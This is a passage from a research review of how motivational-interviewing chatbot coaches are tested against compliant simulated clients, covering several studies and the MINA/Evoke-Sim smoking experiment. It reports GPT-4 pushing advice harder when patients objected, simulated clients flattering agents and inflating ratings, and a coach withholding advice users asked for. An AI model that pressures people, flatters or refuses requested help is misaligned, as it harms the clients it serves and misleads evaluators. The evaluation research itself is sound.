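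An early result on empathy also looks much stronger than the later evidence. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* recounts a trial in which supervisors ranked nine counsellors on empathy, which accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. Magill and colleagues found no significant link between empathy and outcome across 21 samples. They suggest studying the question in ordinary services instead of clinical trials, where therapists are presumably more alike.

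The correlations also leave out some of the resistance that the experiments measured. In sustain talk the client argues against changing, while resistance is directed at the coach or the session. A drinker who answers "fine, whatever you say" may be resisting, but a count of sustain talk would miss it because the drinker has said nothing in favour of drinking.

A realistic simulated client should therefore be more likely to resist when the coach teaches or confronts, but still accept some advice. The size of this effect should vary between clients. Good evoking should bring out the client's reasons for and against change. Researchers could test this with the same ABAB design: one coach would alternate between evoking and prescribing within a session, and they would record whether the client's resistance rises and falls with each switch.

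### Why simulated clients comply

Several features of the usual set-up make simulated clients more likely to agree, including the model training that Yang and colleagues blame. Developers usually tune chatbots on human ratings of their answers, so the models learn to produce answers that people like. *Scaffolding Empathy* warns that this makes resistant and deceptive patients hard to simulate. Google researchers used simulated patients to develop AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, and *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* raises the concern that tuning may have made those patients more obliging, sympathetic and communicative than real ones.

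The client model typically receives the coach's words where a user's request would appear. "Shall we set a quit date?" then looks like a request, which the model has been tuned to help with. An instruction to be reluctant has to counteract that tendency at every turn. Comparing the same model's behaviour as a client before and after tuning would test this explanation directly.

The profile makes agreement even easier. For *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, researchers from Google and Verily took the records of 68 people from a public dataset, including their age, smartwatch measurements of sleep and personality scores. A language model then wrote a sleep profile from each record, with a main concern, sleep goals, reasons for those goals and barriers. The prompt for every reply contained the client's full backstory and the conversation so far.

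A person who half wants to sleep better may never have put the reasons into words, but a simulated client's reasons are written down before the conversation starts. A coach may need only one general question to get them, and a simulated client that tends to be helpful may volunteer them.

After ten turns, the sleep coach had identified the client's main concern in 89.7% of cases and, on average, 71.4% of the client's barriers and 66.4% of the goals. These results could come from a skilful coach working with a guarded client or from an ordinary coach working with a client that readily recited its profile.

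Some prompts go further and supply the change talk itself. The sleep profile's "reasons for goals" are reasons for change, and Zhu and colleagues' smoker profiles list motivations and possible next steps. If the researcher also instructs the client to voice such reasons or to grow more motivated during the session, the amount of change talk partly measures how well the model follows instructions, and a coach could get credit for words the researcher put in the prompt.

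In the basic set-up, nothing carries a simulated client's irritation or lost trust from one turn to the next. A person who has just sat through five minutes of advice may hear the next friendly question as another attempt to manage them. The client model has only the prompt and the transcript, so if it answered the advice politely, the most natural continuation is another polite reply. A capable model could infer from the coach's behaviour that a person would be annoyed by now, but nothing requires it to.

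These causes reinforce one another. Suppose a coach opens by telling a smoker to quit on Monday, and the simulated client's profile mentions a daughter and a morning cough. The client might reply, "You're right, I want to be around for my daughter, and this cough scares me. Monday works." In one turn, the client has disclosed its reasons, produced change talk and committed to a plan, although the coach did nothing to evoke them. That reply is then part of the model's conversation history, which makes a sudden "I don't want to talk about this" less likely on the next turn.

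### Motivational variables and personality traits

SimPatient, the practice system that *Scaffolding Empathy* describes, replaces part of the fixed profile with variables that change during the session. Its simulated patients have alcohol problems, and four quantities represent their state of mind:

- **Control** is the patient's perceived ability to regulate thoughts, emotions and actions around alcohol.
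- **Self-efficacy** is confidence in resisting cravings, coping with triggers and reaching recovery goals.
- **Awareness** is insight into one's own drinking and its consequences.
- **Reward** is how strongly alcohol and reminders of it trigger cravings and automatic behaviour.

The system updates the patient's state after each remark the trainee makes, and a dashboard later shows which remarks changed it. The designers first discussed the state variables, and the feedback trainees would like, with six professional counsellors and five students. The people who later practised with the simulated patients still wanted more resistance and ambivalence from them.

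The choice of variables may help explain this. All four describe the patient's relationship with alcohol, not with the counsellor. A premature instruction to stop drinking might lower the patient's self-efficacy, but the system has no variable for trust that the instruction could damage. A simulated patient can therefore have little insight and strong cravings and still respond pleasantly to every suggestion. Ambivalence is also hard to simulate. High awareness combined with high reward might represent someone who sees the harm and still wants the drink, but the model must then express both sides when its training favours the cooperative one.

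Giving simulated clients personality traits does not by itself make them respond realistically to being told what to do. The clients in *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* had scores for five broad traits, taken from real people's questionnaires. A client with low agreeableness might be curt, but it could be just as curt with a coach who listens as with one who lectures.

In blinded comparisons, human experts judged that the detailed clients portrayed people with the given health conditions and traits more accurately than generic clients. This supports the profiles but doesn't show that the clients react realistically to premature advice. The simulation also leaves out clients who agree to advice and then ignore it, so a coach that tells clients what to do could look more successful than it would be with people.

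*Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* also describes a subtler risk, which is that a coach's particular advice can change what the model assumes about the person it is playing, such as their age or lifestyle. If one coach tells a simulated smoker to quit on Monday and another asks about their worries, the model might in effect play two different smokers. A difference in replies would then reflect two different people rather than one person's reaction to two coaches. The researchers reduce this risk by fixing demographic and personality details in the profile, but they regard the problem as unsolved.

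### The measured gap in customer service

Few studies compare simulated and human clients on the same tasks, and the largest one in this report comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an automated agent changes flights or handles shop orders for a customer normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the same customers, and also tried 31 different models in the role. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout the main comparison, so differences in the results came from the customers.

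The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were easier to deal with in several ways. GPT-4o, for example, used polite language in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give their details at the start. When a conversation went badly, they tended to try another approach politely, while people complained. Many of these figures come from word matching, so they measure style more reliably than frustration.

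A simulator that is harder for the agent is not necessarily more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models tuned specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions. Their index of similarity to people, which runs from 0 to 100, combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. The four specialised models scored from 46.9 to 67.2, below the best general-purpose simulator at 76.0. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

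Telling the model to behave more like a person did not help much either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini this way, using what they had learned about human customers. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap between simulated and human success rates widened. A different prompt might work better, but one that makes the client terse may also make it unrealistic in other ways.

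Simulated customers also tended to rate the service more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were 1.11 points above the human ratings, a gap of 55% of the scale's length, and its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were also higher. Its judgments of whether the task had been completed were slightly stricter than people's. Coaching studies that ask a simulated client how understood it felt may have a similar problem, because a high rating could come from the model's tendency to be polite.

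Differences between human and simulated clients can matter for training as well as testing. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method for varying simulated users' styles, including making them terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague, and checking them against records of human conversations. Agents trained with these users had 23% more task success with live humans than agents trained with default simulated users. The study measured task success, so it doesn't establish that similar training would make a coach better at evoking a client's own reasons for change.

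Some of this should carry over to coaching. Researchers build simulated smokers from the same kinds of model and often put the whole profile in the prompt, so the simulated smokers are likely to be similarly polite and to disclose information early. Any score that improves when the client cooperates will probably be too high.

The size of the gap does not carry over to coaching, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. A customer who wants a refund has a fixed goal and usually wants the agent to succeed, whereas an ambivalent smoker may not want the outcome the coach is working towards. τ-bench also checks success in a database, which friendly words alone cannot change, while a coaching test may count the client's change talk or commitment. An agreeable client produces these directly, so the inflation in coaching could exceed the 14 points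 seen in customer service. Only a comparison with human clients can measure it.

Such a comparison would also need a different human group, because Zhou and colleagues' participants acted out goals the researchers assigned. People pretending to be ambivalent about smoking would give up nothing by agreeing to a quit date, so they too might comply more readily than real smokers.

Testing with compliant simulated clients may put coaches in the wrong order if it raises some scores more than others. An equal gain for every coach would leave the order unchanged. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites studies in which changing the simulator reordered the systems being tested. Coaching is likely to show the same effect because teaching and confronting provoke resistance in people but not in a compliant client, so the coaches that prescribe most should gain most.

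## What language-model coaches do in test sessions

Compliant clients can hide prescribing only if language-model coaches do prescribe. Several research groups have tested these coaches in motivational interviewing sessions, with clients ranging from actors to the fixed text of old conversations. Almost none of these groups recorded when in a session the prescribing began, which is needed to detect drift.

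### Drift with clients who objected

Flinders University's news release *Can AI coach us to a healthier future?* describes the clearest case. Candice Oster's team had GPT-4 coach simulated patients and analysed the conversations with a popular tool for assessing MI skills. The model began well, using complex reflections and affirmations, trying to collaborate, and avoiding confrontation. Later it spent long stretches telling patients what to do, including in long bulleted lists of suggestions. It also tried to end the conversation, and when patients reacted badly to its advice, it pushed the advice harder.

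The release gives no scores and doesn't say who played the patients. The full paper is probably a 2025 preprint by Oster and colleagues on whether chatbots can deliver MI. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises that preprint. In the preprint, human actors played the patients in 45-minute conversations with GPT-4o, which scored 2.5 on MITI's technical measure and 2.7 on the relational one, both below "fair".

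Drift can therefore happen even when the client isn't compliant. GPT-4 kept pressing its advice, although the patients' objections were a reason to go back to evoking. This inference holds whoever played the patients, because the release records that they objected. The release doesn't count the sessions in which GPT-4 changed course, so it doesn't show how often drift happens.

Compliant clients could still have hidden much of the problem, because a coach can insist on its advice only when a client disagrees. If the patients had thanked GPT-4 for its first list, the transcripts would contain the list but no argument about it. A client who objects may also provoke more prescribing, because the coach can respond to each objection by repeating its advice. The same coach could then be recorded as persuading more often with a resistant client than with a compliant one, even if it were equally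 inclined to prescribe to both.

The release doesn't explain why the model's advice came late. Planning belongs towards the end of an MI session, so some late advice is normal, but the patients' reactions suggest that this advice came before they were ready. By that stage the conversation also contained enough detail about each patient for the model to offer specific suggestions, which developers tune chatbots to do. A third possibility is that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. Jha and colleagues suggest that the preprint's low scores may be due to its simple prompt.

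### Fine-tuned coaches and role-playing researchers

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much better scores in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*. They took three open models that work well in Chinese and trained them further on 2,000 counselling dialogues, which GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI. Two researchers then played clients who wanted help with problems such as diet, phone use or insomnia. Each client's written profile gave the reasons behind the behaviour and a starting level of readiness to change. The client's motivation could rise only if the coach addressed those reasons.

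Two graduate students used MITI to score 30 of these conversations, mixed with 30 human sessions from AnnoMI that Hu and colleagues had translated into Chinese. The models' technical scores averaged between 3.94 and 4.00, compared with 3.92 for the human sessions. Their relational scores ranged from 3.61 to 4.00, compared with 3.95. The models compared less favourably on behaviour counts.

| Average per session | Three fine-tuned models | Human sessions |
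|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 17.4 to 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Persuading | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Persuading with permission | 0 to 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Giving information | 3.2 to 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Words per coach volley | 44 to 52 | 24 |
| Words per client volley | 11 to 15 | 21 |

The models tried to persuade clients about twice as often per session as the human coaches did, in sessions with a third as many exchanges. Spoken sessions contain many very short turns, so word counts are a better basis for comparison than exchanges. Going by the average word counts, the models tried to persuade roughly 3.6 times per 1,000 words and the human coaches 1.1 times. The human coaches had permission for about a third of their attempts, compared with about 4% for the models.

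The models also produced about 80% of the words in their sessions, compared with 53% for the human coaches. Hu and colleagues note that typing and translation may account for some of this difference. Still, a client who contributes a fifth of the words has little opportunity to argue for change.

The global scores barely reflected this. The raters gave all three models a 4 for cultivating change talk in every session, so that score did not distinguish sessions with a lot of persuading from sessions with little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models are highly capable of avoiding non-adherent behaviour, partly because adherent acts made up an average of 72% to 78% of all adherent and non-adherent acts for the models and 73% for the human coaches. Calculating the share from the average counts instead gives 60% to 74% for the models and 76% for the human coaches, so the apparent equality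 depends on the averaging method.

The human sessions were probably not a demanding standard. Hu and colleagues sampled 30 of them at random from AnnoMI, so about five were probably demonstrations of poor motivational interviewing. The models still used more persuasion than the human average.

Hu and colleagues don't report when in the session the models used persuasion, and the client profiles were not clearly set up to penalise it. The profiles specified what would raise a client's motivation, but a coach could arguably meet that condition by prescribing solutions. For example, if a client overeats because of stress, a list of ways to relieve stress addresses the reason for the overeating.

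### Aimi and the reluctance to advise

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach, Aimi, designed to follow the four tasks of MI in order. For each client message, Aimi sends several separate requests to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model judges whether the client has met the goals of the current task, and Aimi moves to the next task only if they have. In another, the model chooses a strategy suited to that task, and in a third it writes the reply. If a client begins to redefine their goals during planning, Aimi goes back to evoking.

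Eighteen adults in Singapore each had three typed sessions of about 20 minutes, one with the language-model coach Aimi, one with a human coach who had recently trained in motivational interviewing (MI), and one with a scripted chatbot that offered preset answers. One MI expert coded all the transcripts with version 2.0 of the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC).

| Median per session | Aimi | Novice human coach | Scripted chatbot |
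|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Client change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

All three coaches, including the chatbot that only followed a script, reached the maximum for MI-consistent behaviour, so that measure is little help in comparing Aimi with a skilled coach. The amount of change talk did differ. Participants' personalities don't explain the difference, because the same people talked with all three coaches. The order of the sessions might explain it, because Shenoi and colleagues could not fully balance it. With the scripted chatbot, the amount of change talk also depended on which answers the script offered.

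Participants complained mainly that Aimi reflected too much and gave too little advice. One said that when they asked Aimi for a suggestion, it replied with another question. MI lets a coach advise a client who asks, so Aimi seems to have made the opposite mistake from GPT-4 in the Flinders study. Developers can evidently build a language-model coach that holds back from prescribing, but it can hold back too much.

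These complaints also show a weakness of role-play. Shenoi and colleagues asked participants to act as someone physically inactive, but 12 of the 18 had met physical activity guidelines in the previous week. People who already exercise have their reasons ready, so change talk comes easily to them, and they have no inactive habit to defend. Evoking those reasons may feel like a delay before the useful part. If the researchers had ranked coaches by user satisfaction, a coach that prescribed might well have ranked first.

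Some of the demand for advice may be genuine, however, and people playing a role don't always go along with advice. The people playing patients in the Flinders study reacted against it, perhaps because of their instructions or acting skill. Replacing a simulated client with a human volunteer doesn't guarantee that they will push back.

### GPTCoach and people talking about themselves

In *GPTCoach* by Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), sixteen people discussed their own physical activity, rather than playing a role, with a coach built on GPT-4. The coach could look up three months of data from their devices, and it followed the first conversation of Active Choices, a clinically tested coaching programme. The coach's developers had interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential clients, and one design principle they drew from the interviews was to avoid being prescriptive. The coach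 ended each conversation by generating an activity plan.

Jörke and colleagues hired trained coders, who used MITI and found that 93% of GPTCoach's behaviours were MI-consistent or neutral. GPTCoach was also more consistent with MI than plain GPT-4. Both coaches used the same underlying model, so this comparison supports the idea that careful design reduces prescribing.

The 93% includes behaviours that MITI classes as neutral, such as giving information and persuading with permission, so a coach can do a lot of both without lowering the figure. Shenoi and colleagues later cite the result as 93.3% "MI-consistent", without mentioning the neutral behaviours. The same calculation with Hu and colleagues' average counts gives 92% to 95% for the fine-tuned models and 96% for the human sessions, so coaches that persuaded at very different rates are only a few points apart. Like MITI's totals, the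 measure doesn't record when behaviours occur, so it can't show drift.

Testing a coach with real users is better than role-play in one respect, because they are talking about their own lives and have something at stake. But people who sign up to try an activity coach may already want to be more active. If so, they would be ready for a plan, and advice that would put off an ambivalent person might suit them.

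### Fixed transcripts

Researchers can avoid compliant clients by using no live client. Jha and colleagues chose this method partly because earlier studies had found simulated clients unrealistically agreeable. They kept the client's words from existing conversations and had language models write new replies for the therapist. Before each reply, the model was given the original conversation up to that point, but not its own earlier replies.

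Jha and colleagues tested ten models on 96 conversations adapted from MI training videos and remembered clinical encounters. A psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's side of each to follow MI as closely as possible. Coders using MITI found no non-adherent behaviour by any of the ten models. The team then tested the three best models on 34 recorded sessions with patients who used alcohol, tobacco or other drugs. All three scored "good" on MITI's four main measures, and in most sessions Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the psychiatrist who had conducted them.

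The method can't show how a client would respond to the model, because the client's replies come from a recorded session. In one session, a man describes his father drinking early in the morning, and the psychiatrist asks whether the father diluted his drink. Gemini replaced this question with a reflection about the line the client had drawn between acceptable and unacceptable drinking. The client's next words were still that his father diluted nothing, and they would have been the same if Gemini had told him to give up alcohol that day.

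A fixed client therefore can't object to advice or accept it. The coach's mistakes also don't carry over to the next turn, because the psychiatrist's question replaces the model's advice in the conversation. Each reply continues a conversation led by a trained person, which gives the model several turns of MI to imitate. The kind of drift seen in the Flinders study, where one piece of advice led to an argument and then to more advice, could not develop under these conditions. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single turns in context, not full conversations.

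Their result limits how far one can generalise from the Flinders study. Language models can avoid persuading and confronting when they are given detailed instructions and a well-conducted conversation to continue. They also reflected far more than the psychiatrist in the recorded sessions. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, and their median reply was 27 to 46 words, compared with seven. Jha and colleagues warn that this advantage may be an artefact of the MITI code, which gives no credit for a well-timed "yeah".

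*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) used a similar method on a larger scale. GPT-4o mini wrote a reply for each of 3,706 therapist turns in 154 public recordings of MI. The researchers had used MITI to select the recordings, but they didn't apply it to the model's replies. Instead, they used an automatic measure of how similar each reply was in meaning to what the therapist had said. The average was 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. A second automatic measure, of how well the reply fitted the conversation, averaged 0.72 out of 1.

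Both measures fell slightly as sessions went on, with an average slope of −0.0005. If that is the change per turn, the total fall over an average session of 24 turns is about 0.01. Teferra and colleagues suggest that the model may lose coherence or drift off topic in longer conversations. But the model received the human therapist's side of the conversation at every turn, so its own earlier mistakes could not affect its later replies.

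The decline isn't evidence of prescribing either. Where the model's replies differed most from the therapists', the therapists were often clarifying something or closing the session while the model was still offering empathy and reflections. A model would score low for similarity whether it kept evoking after the therapist had begun to plan or prescribed while the therapist was evoking.

### Results by type of client

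According to Jha and colleagues, Kiuchi and colleagues (2025) ran sessions in Japanese in which Claude 3 Opus played the client and either GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus played the coach. Human experts gave the coaches MITI global scores between 2 and 3.5.

| Study | Client | Coach | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flinders University | Simulated patients, probably actors | GPT-4 | Tool for MI skills, probably MITI | Good start, then long lists of advice and doubling down |
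| Kiuchi and colleagues, cited by Jha and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | MITI global scores by experts | 2 to 3.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Two researchers in roles | Three fine-tuned models | MITI by two graduate students | Global scores near 4, but about twice as much persuading as in human sessions |
| Shenoi and colleagues | 18 adults in a role | Aimi | MISC by one expert | Median of 100% MI-consistent; complaints of too little advice |
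| Jörke and colleagues | 16 people as themselves | GPTCoach | MITI by trained coders | 93% MI-consistent or neutral |
| Jha and colleagues | 96 adapted and 34 recorded conversations, fixed | Ten models, then the best three | MITI by a psychiatrist and a psychologist | No non-adherent behaviour in the 96 |
| Teferra and colleagues | 154 recorded sessions, fixed | GPT-4o mini | Similarity to the therapist, no fidelity code | 0.29 and 0.72, with a slight fall over the session |

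The scores don't rise steadily with how easy the client was. The coaches that talked to a language model scored near the bottom, though they should be near the top if compliance were the main influence. That comparison is weak because those sessions also differed from the others in language, coach and raters. Only the fixed transcripts, in which nobody could respond to the coach, had a count of zero for non-adherent behaviour.

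The design of the coach fits the results better. The Flinders coach probably had a simple prompt, and it drifted. Coaches with detailed prompts, separate steps for each task or further training did better, as did the smoking chatbot in Ali's thesis. The comparison between GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 also fits this pattern. So there is some support for the claim that language-model coaches prescribe by default when they have little guidance, but the claim doesn't extend to every coach built for MI.

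Session length could explain part of the difference. The conversations in the preprint lasted 45 minutes, while Aimi's lasted about 20 minutes and the fine-tuned models' had fewer than 20 exchanges. Some of the better coaches' sessions may have ended before the coaches began to drift. The models were also old by current standards, as none of the studies tested one released after May 2025.

None of these studies tested the same coach with both a compliant client and a resistant one, so they can't show how much the client contributed to any score. It would be easier to find out whether persuasion increased as a session went on, because coders have already worked through the full conversations with Aimi, GPTCoach and the fine-tuned models. Researchers could count the persuasion in the first and second halves separately.

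## A confrontational coach that succeeds with compliant clients

Zhu and colleagues ran the comparison missing from those studies by testing three coaches for smokers with two kinds of simulated client, one that tends to comply and one that reacts to how the coach behaves. Each coach met each kind of client 83 times, once for every smoker profile, for a total of 498 sessions. The coach instructed to pressure and confront clients got a commitment to change from 89% of the compliant clients and none of the reactive ones.

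### The three coaches

The same model, GPT-5.2, played every coach and every client, so no coach had an advantage in raw ability. The coaches differed in their instructions and in what they could see of the session.

- **MINA** (for "MI Non-Adherent") plays an untrained novice who thinks smokers just need telling what to do. Its instructions call for closed questions, unrequested advice, frightening statements about smoking, and more pressure whenever the client hesitates.
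- **MIBot v6.3A** is one of the two versions of the smoking chatbot in Ali's thesis, the one that smokers rated as more empathic. Its instructions call for short replies, complex reflections and no advice without permission. It should wait for signs of readiness before planning, and go back to evoking if the client seems defensive.
- **MI-Evoke** has MIBot's instructions plus an extra step. Before each reply, a separate request to the model picks one or two techniques from a list that leaves out confronting and persuading without permission. The coach then writes a reply that uses them.

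*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers and MI clinicians wrote MIBot's instructions. Their first prompt was short and relied on the model's own knowledge of MI. The clinicians then read its conversations with researchers who played smokers and with simulated smokers, one of which was prompted to be sceptical, exhausted and unwilling to commit to even a small change. They found the coach wordy and too quick to bring up smoking, and the team added detailed instructions on when to begin planning. These fixes are consistent with the claim that language-model coaches prescribe by default, but the team didn't count how often the early versions rushed.

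### The two clients

The compliant client in this study is a profile-only client, the usual design in earlier work. From the start, its prompt contains the smoker's whole profile, including motivations, barriers and possible next steps. The prompt also describes the client as ambivalent about quitting and limits each reply to one short sentence. It has no rules about when to disclose something or how to react to the coach. It also doesn't tell the client to comply, so any compliance comes from the model and the set-up.

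The reactive client, Evoke-Sim, uses the same profiles and one-sentence limit, but software controls what information the model receives, starting with only the smoker's background. After each remark, language-model classifiers label what the coach asked for, which MITI behaviours the coach used, and whether the client's reply was change talk, sustain talk or neutral. Fixed rules based on these labels then determine what the client may disclose and when it must refuse.

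A session can pass through three stages, in order and without going back:

1. **Evoking ambivalence.** The client has to voice at least one remark in favour of changing and one against. If this hasn't happened within 10 client turns, the client ends the session.
2. **Evoking change talk.** The client's recent remarks have to lean clearly towards change.
3. **Evoking commitment.** The coach succeeds if the client commits to changing after the two of them have discussed possible next steps.

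Stage 2 ends and stage 3 begins when the client's change score reaches 3. The software calculates this score from the client's last ten replies, subtracting the number that contain sustain talk from the number that contain change talk. For example, five replies with change talk, two with sustain talk and three neutral ones give a score of 5 − 2 = 3.

The score also has a floor, and a client who reaches it in stage 2 or 3 leaves. The floor depends on how the human smoker behind the profile rated their confidence, the importance of quitting and their readiness, each from 0 to 10. If *R* is the sum of the three ratings, then

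*k* = (*R* − 4) / 5, rounded down and kept between 0 and 3

floor = −3 − *k*

A smoker with ratings of 3, 6 and 5 has a total of 14, so *k* is 2 and the floor is −5. A less willing smoker, with a total of 8, has a floor of −3 and so leaves after less sustain talk.

Under the reveal policy, the client discloses at most one new item from its profile per turn, and only if the coach asks for that kind of item. It refuses if the coach asks for three or more kinds at once. During stages 1 and 2, the coach can obtain only desires, abilities, reasons and needs, and the client refuses to discuss next steps or commitment. In stage 3, the whole profile becomes available.

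The client follows a separate rule when the coach persuades or confronts. In stage 1, the client expresses dismay and refuses to share what the coach asked for. In stages 2 and 3, it expresses dismay and argues for continuing to smoke, citing any barriers it has already disclosed.

The client also leaves if the coach keeps asking for commitment too early, but Zhu and colleagues describe the limit inconsistently. Their summary table gives the limit as three requests during stages 1 and 2, while their text gives it as more than three. In the appendix, the algorithm marks the session for ending once the client has refused three requests, and the instruction for the client's parting remark describes a coach who asked again after those refusals. So the limit is three refusals, and the client probably leaves at the fourth request.

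Requests don't count towards this limit if the coach persuades or confronts in the same turn. MINA could therefore demand a commitment many times without reaching the limit, although the client would still react to each demand with dismay.

### Commitment with each client

| Client | Coach | Voiced both sides | Reached commitment | Final change score | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-only | MINA | 0.92 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
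| Profile-only | MIBot | 0.95 | 0.94 | 4.9 | 28.5 |
| Profile-only | MI-Evoke | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Evoke-Sim | MINA | 0.49 | 0.00 | −2.0 | 18.6 |
| Evoke-Sim | MIBot | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.9 | 33.5 |
| Evoke-Sim | MI-Evoke | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.1 | 18.5 |

With profile-only clients, MINA reached commitment in about 74 of 83 sessions, MIBot in 78 and MI-Evoke in all 83. These differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01), so the gap among the coaches was still partly visible with compliant clients. But a developer who tested only MINA and saw an 89% success rate would have little reason to suspect that it was bullying its clients. The final change scores would not have revealed the problem either, since they did not differ significantly among the three coaches (p = 0.65).

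With Evoke-Sim, the same coaches reached commitment in 0, about 19 and about 82 sessions. MIBot always got its clients to express both sides of their ambivalence, but about 60 of its 83 sessions then stalled in stage 2.

The profile items that clients disclosed help explain where MIBot stopped making progress. MIBot drew out 90% of clients' barriers but only 32% of their motivations, whereas MI-Evoke drew out about half of each. MIBot's clients therefore argued mainly for smoking, which, according to MI theory, should strengthen their attachment to it. The simulation builds in this effect by lowering the score after each remark against change.

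Evoke-Sim also made clients less forthcoming. Profile-only clients took about 5 turns to tell MIBot a quarter of the information they could disclose, while clients with Evoke-Sim took about 17. Some profile-only clients disclosed as much as 20% of this information in the first few turns, far more than the human smokers did.

### Fidelity scores for the same coaches

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 give every session MITI global scores, and used the classifier's labels to count behaviours. The last column below is the average number of non-adherent acts divided by the average number of turns.

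| Client | Coach | Cultivating change talk | Softening sustain talk | Partnership | Empathy | Complex reflections | Non-adherent acts | Per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-only | MINA | 3.94 | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 65% | 18.5 | 0.70 |
| Profile-only | MIBot | 4.93 | 4.47 | 4.71 | 4.69 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Profile-only | MI-Evoke | 4.90 | 4.33 | 4.22 | 4.31 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
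| Evoke-Sim | MINA | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 68% | 12.5 | 0.67 |
| Evoke-Sim | MIBot | 3.90 | 2.86 | 4.04 | 4.45 | 96% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Evoke-Sim | MI-Evoke | 4.94 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.16 | 86% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

MINA's score for cultivating change talk fell from 3.94 with profile-only clients to 1.06 with Evoke-Sim clients. This score is supposed to rate the coach, and MINA's instructions were identical in both conditions. The grading model evidently gave MINA credit for change talk that the profile-only clients would have offered almost anyone. As a result, MINA's technical score with those clients was (3.94 + 1.88) / 2 = 2.91, just below the MITI threshold of 3 for "fair". With Evoke-Sim clients, it was 1.03.

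MINA persuaded and confronted clients at a nearly constant rate of about 0.7 times per turn. The raw totals fell from 18.5 to 12.5 with harder clients because the sessions were shorter.

The number of non-adherent acts per turn is therefore the most reliable measure for a coach like MINA. It depended least on the client, and it clearly distinguished MINA from the other two coaches even when the clients were compliant. MINA's confrontational style also showed in its partnership score, which was about 1 with both clients. The rate of commitment, the amount of change talk and the score for cultivating change talk are much less reliable, because a compliant client can raise all three by itself.

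However, a measure can be stable without being useful. MINA's percentage of complex reflections hardly changed with the client and was well above MITI's 50% threshold for "good" both times.

The non-adherent count is also of little use for comparing coaches that avoid obvious prescribing. MIBot and MI-Evoke both scored close to zero, so the count can't show which of them evoked better. Their ranking on the global scores depended on the client. Averaged over the four scales, MIBot led by 4.70 to 4.44 with profile-only clients, but MI-Evoke led by 4.37 to 3.81 with Evoke-Sim.

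Despite this reversal, the grading model may have been right about MIBot in both conditions, because a coach's words depend on the client's even when its instructions stay the same. If MIBot responded to sustain talk by asking more about barriers, the drop in its score for softening sustain talk, from 4.47 to 2.86, was partly deserved. This explanation is less convincing for MINA because its rate of non-adherent acts barely changed.

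A good fidelity code can identify a blatantly confrontational coach even when clients are compliant, provided that someone checks the relevant part of the results. Compliant clients are a bigger problem when the test relies on outcomes, or when the coaches are so similar that only clients' reactions would distinguish them.

### What the rules decide in advance

MINA's rate of zero is largely due to Evoke-Sim's design. In stage 1, the client refuses whenever MINA persuades or confronts, and from stage 2 onwards it argues for smoking. If a coach persuades or confronts in four of ten consecutive turns in stage 2, and the client responds each time with sustain talk, the session can't move on. Even if the other six replies are all change talk, the score is only 6 − 4 = 2. MINA averaged 12.5 non-adherent acts in 18.6 turns, so it had very little chance.

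The experiments with human clients support the direction of this rule, but Magill and colleagues found correlations too weak to support a rule that works every time. Zhu and colleagues did not test MINA with human smokers, so its success rate with them could be well above zero.

The 89% figure is more informative because no rule required that result. The profile-only client was told to be ambivalent and could object, but it usually ended up committing to change.

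MINA did not test prescribing alone, because its instructions also listed six questions to explore, including what the client liked least about smoking and how quitting would affect their life. If the conversation stalled, MINA was supposed to soften its tone temporarily to draw out some change talk. Some of its success with profile-only clients may have come from these questions. A coach that only gave orders might have done worse, and a cleaner experiment would remove the questions.

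MI-Evoke's 99% has the opposite problem. MI-Evoke chooses its techniques by reading the simulator's record of the session, which includes the current stage, that stage's goal, the change score and the label for the client's latest remark. It can therefore tell when the client will stop refusing to discuss next steps, while MIBot has to guess this from the conversation. MI-Evoke's instructions also limit it to one question at a time, which suits a client that refuses broad requests.

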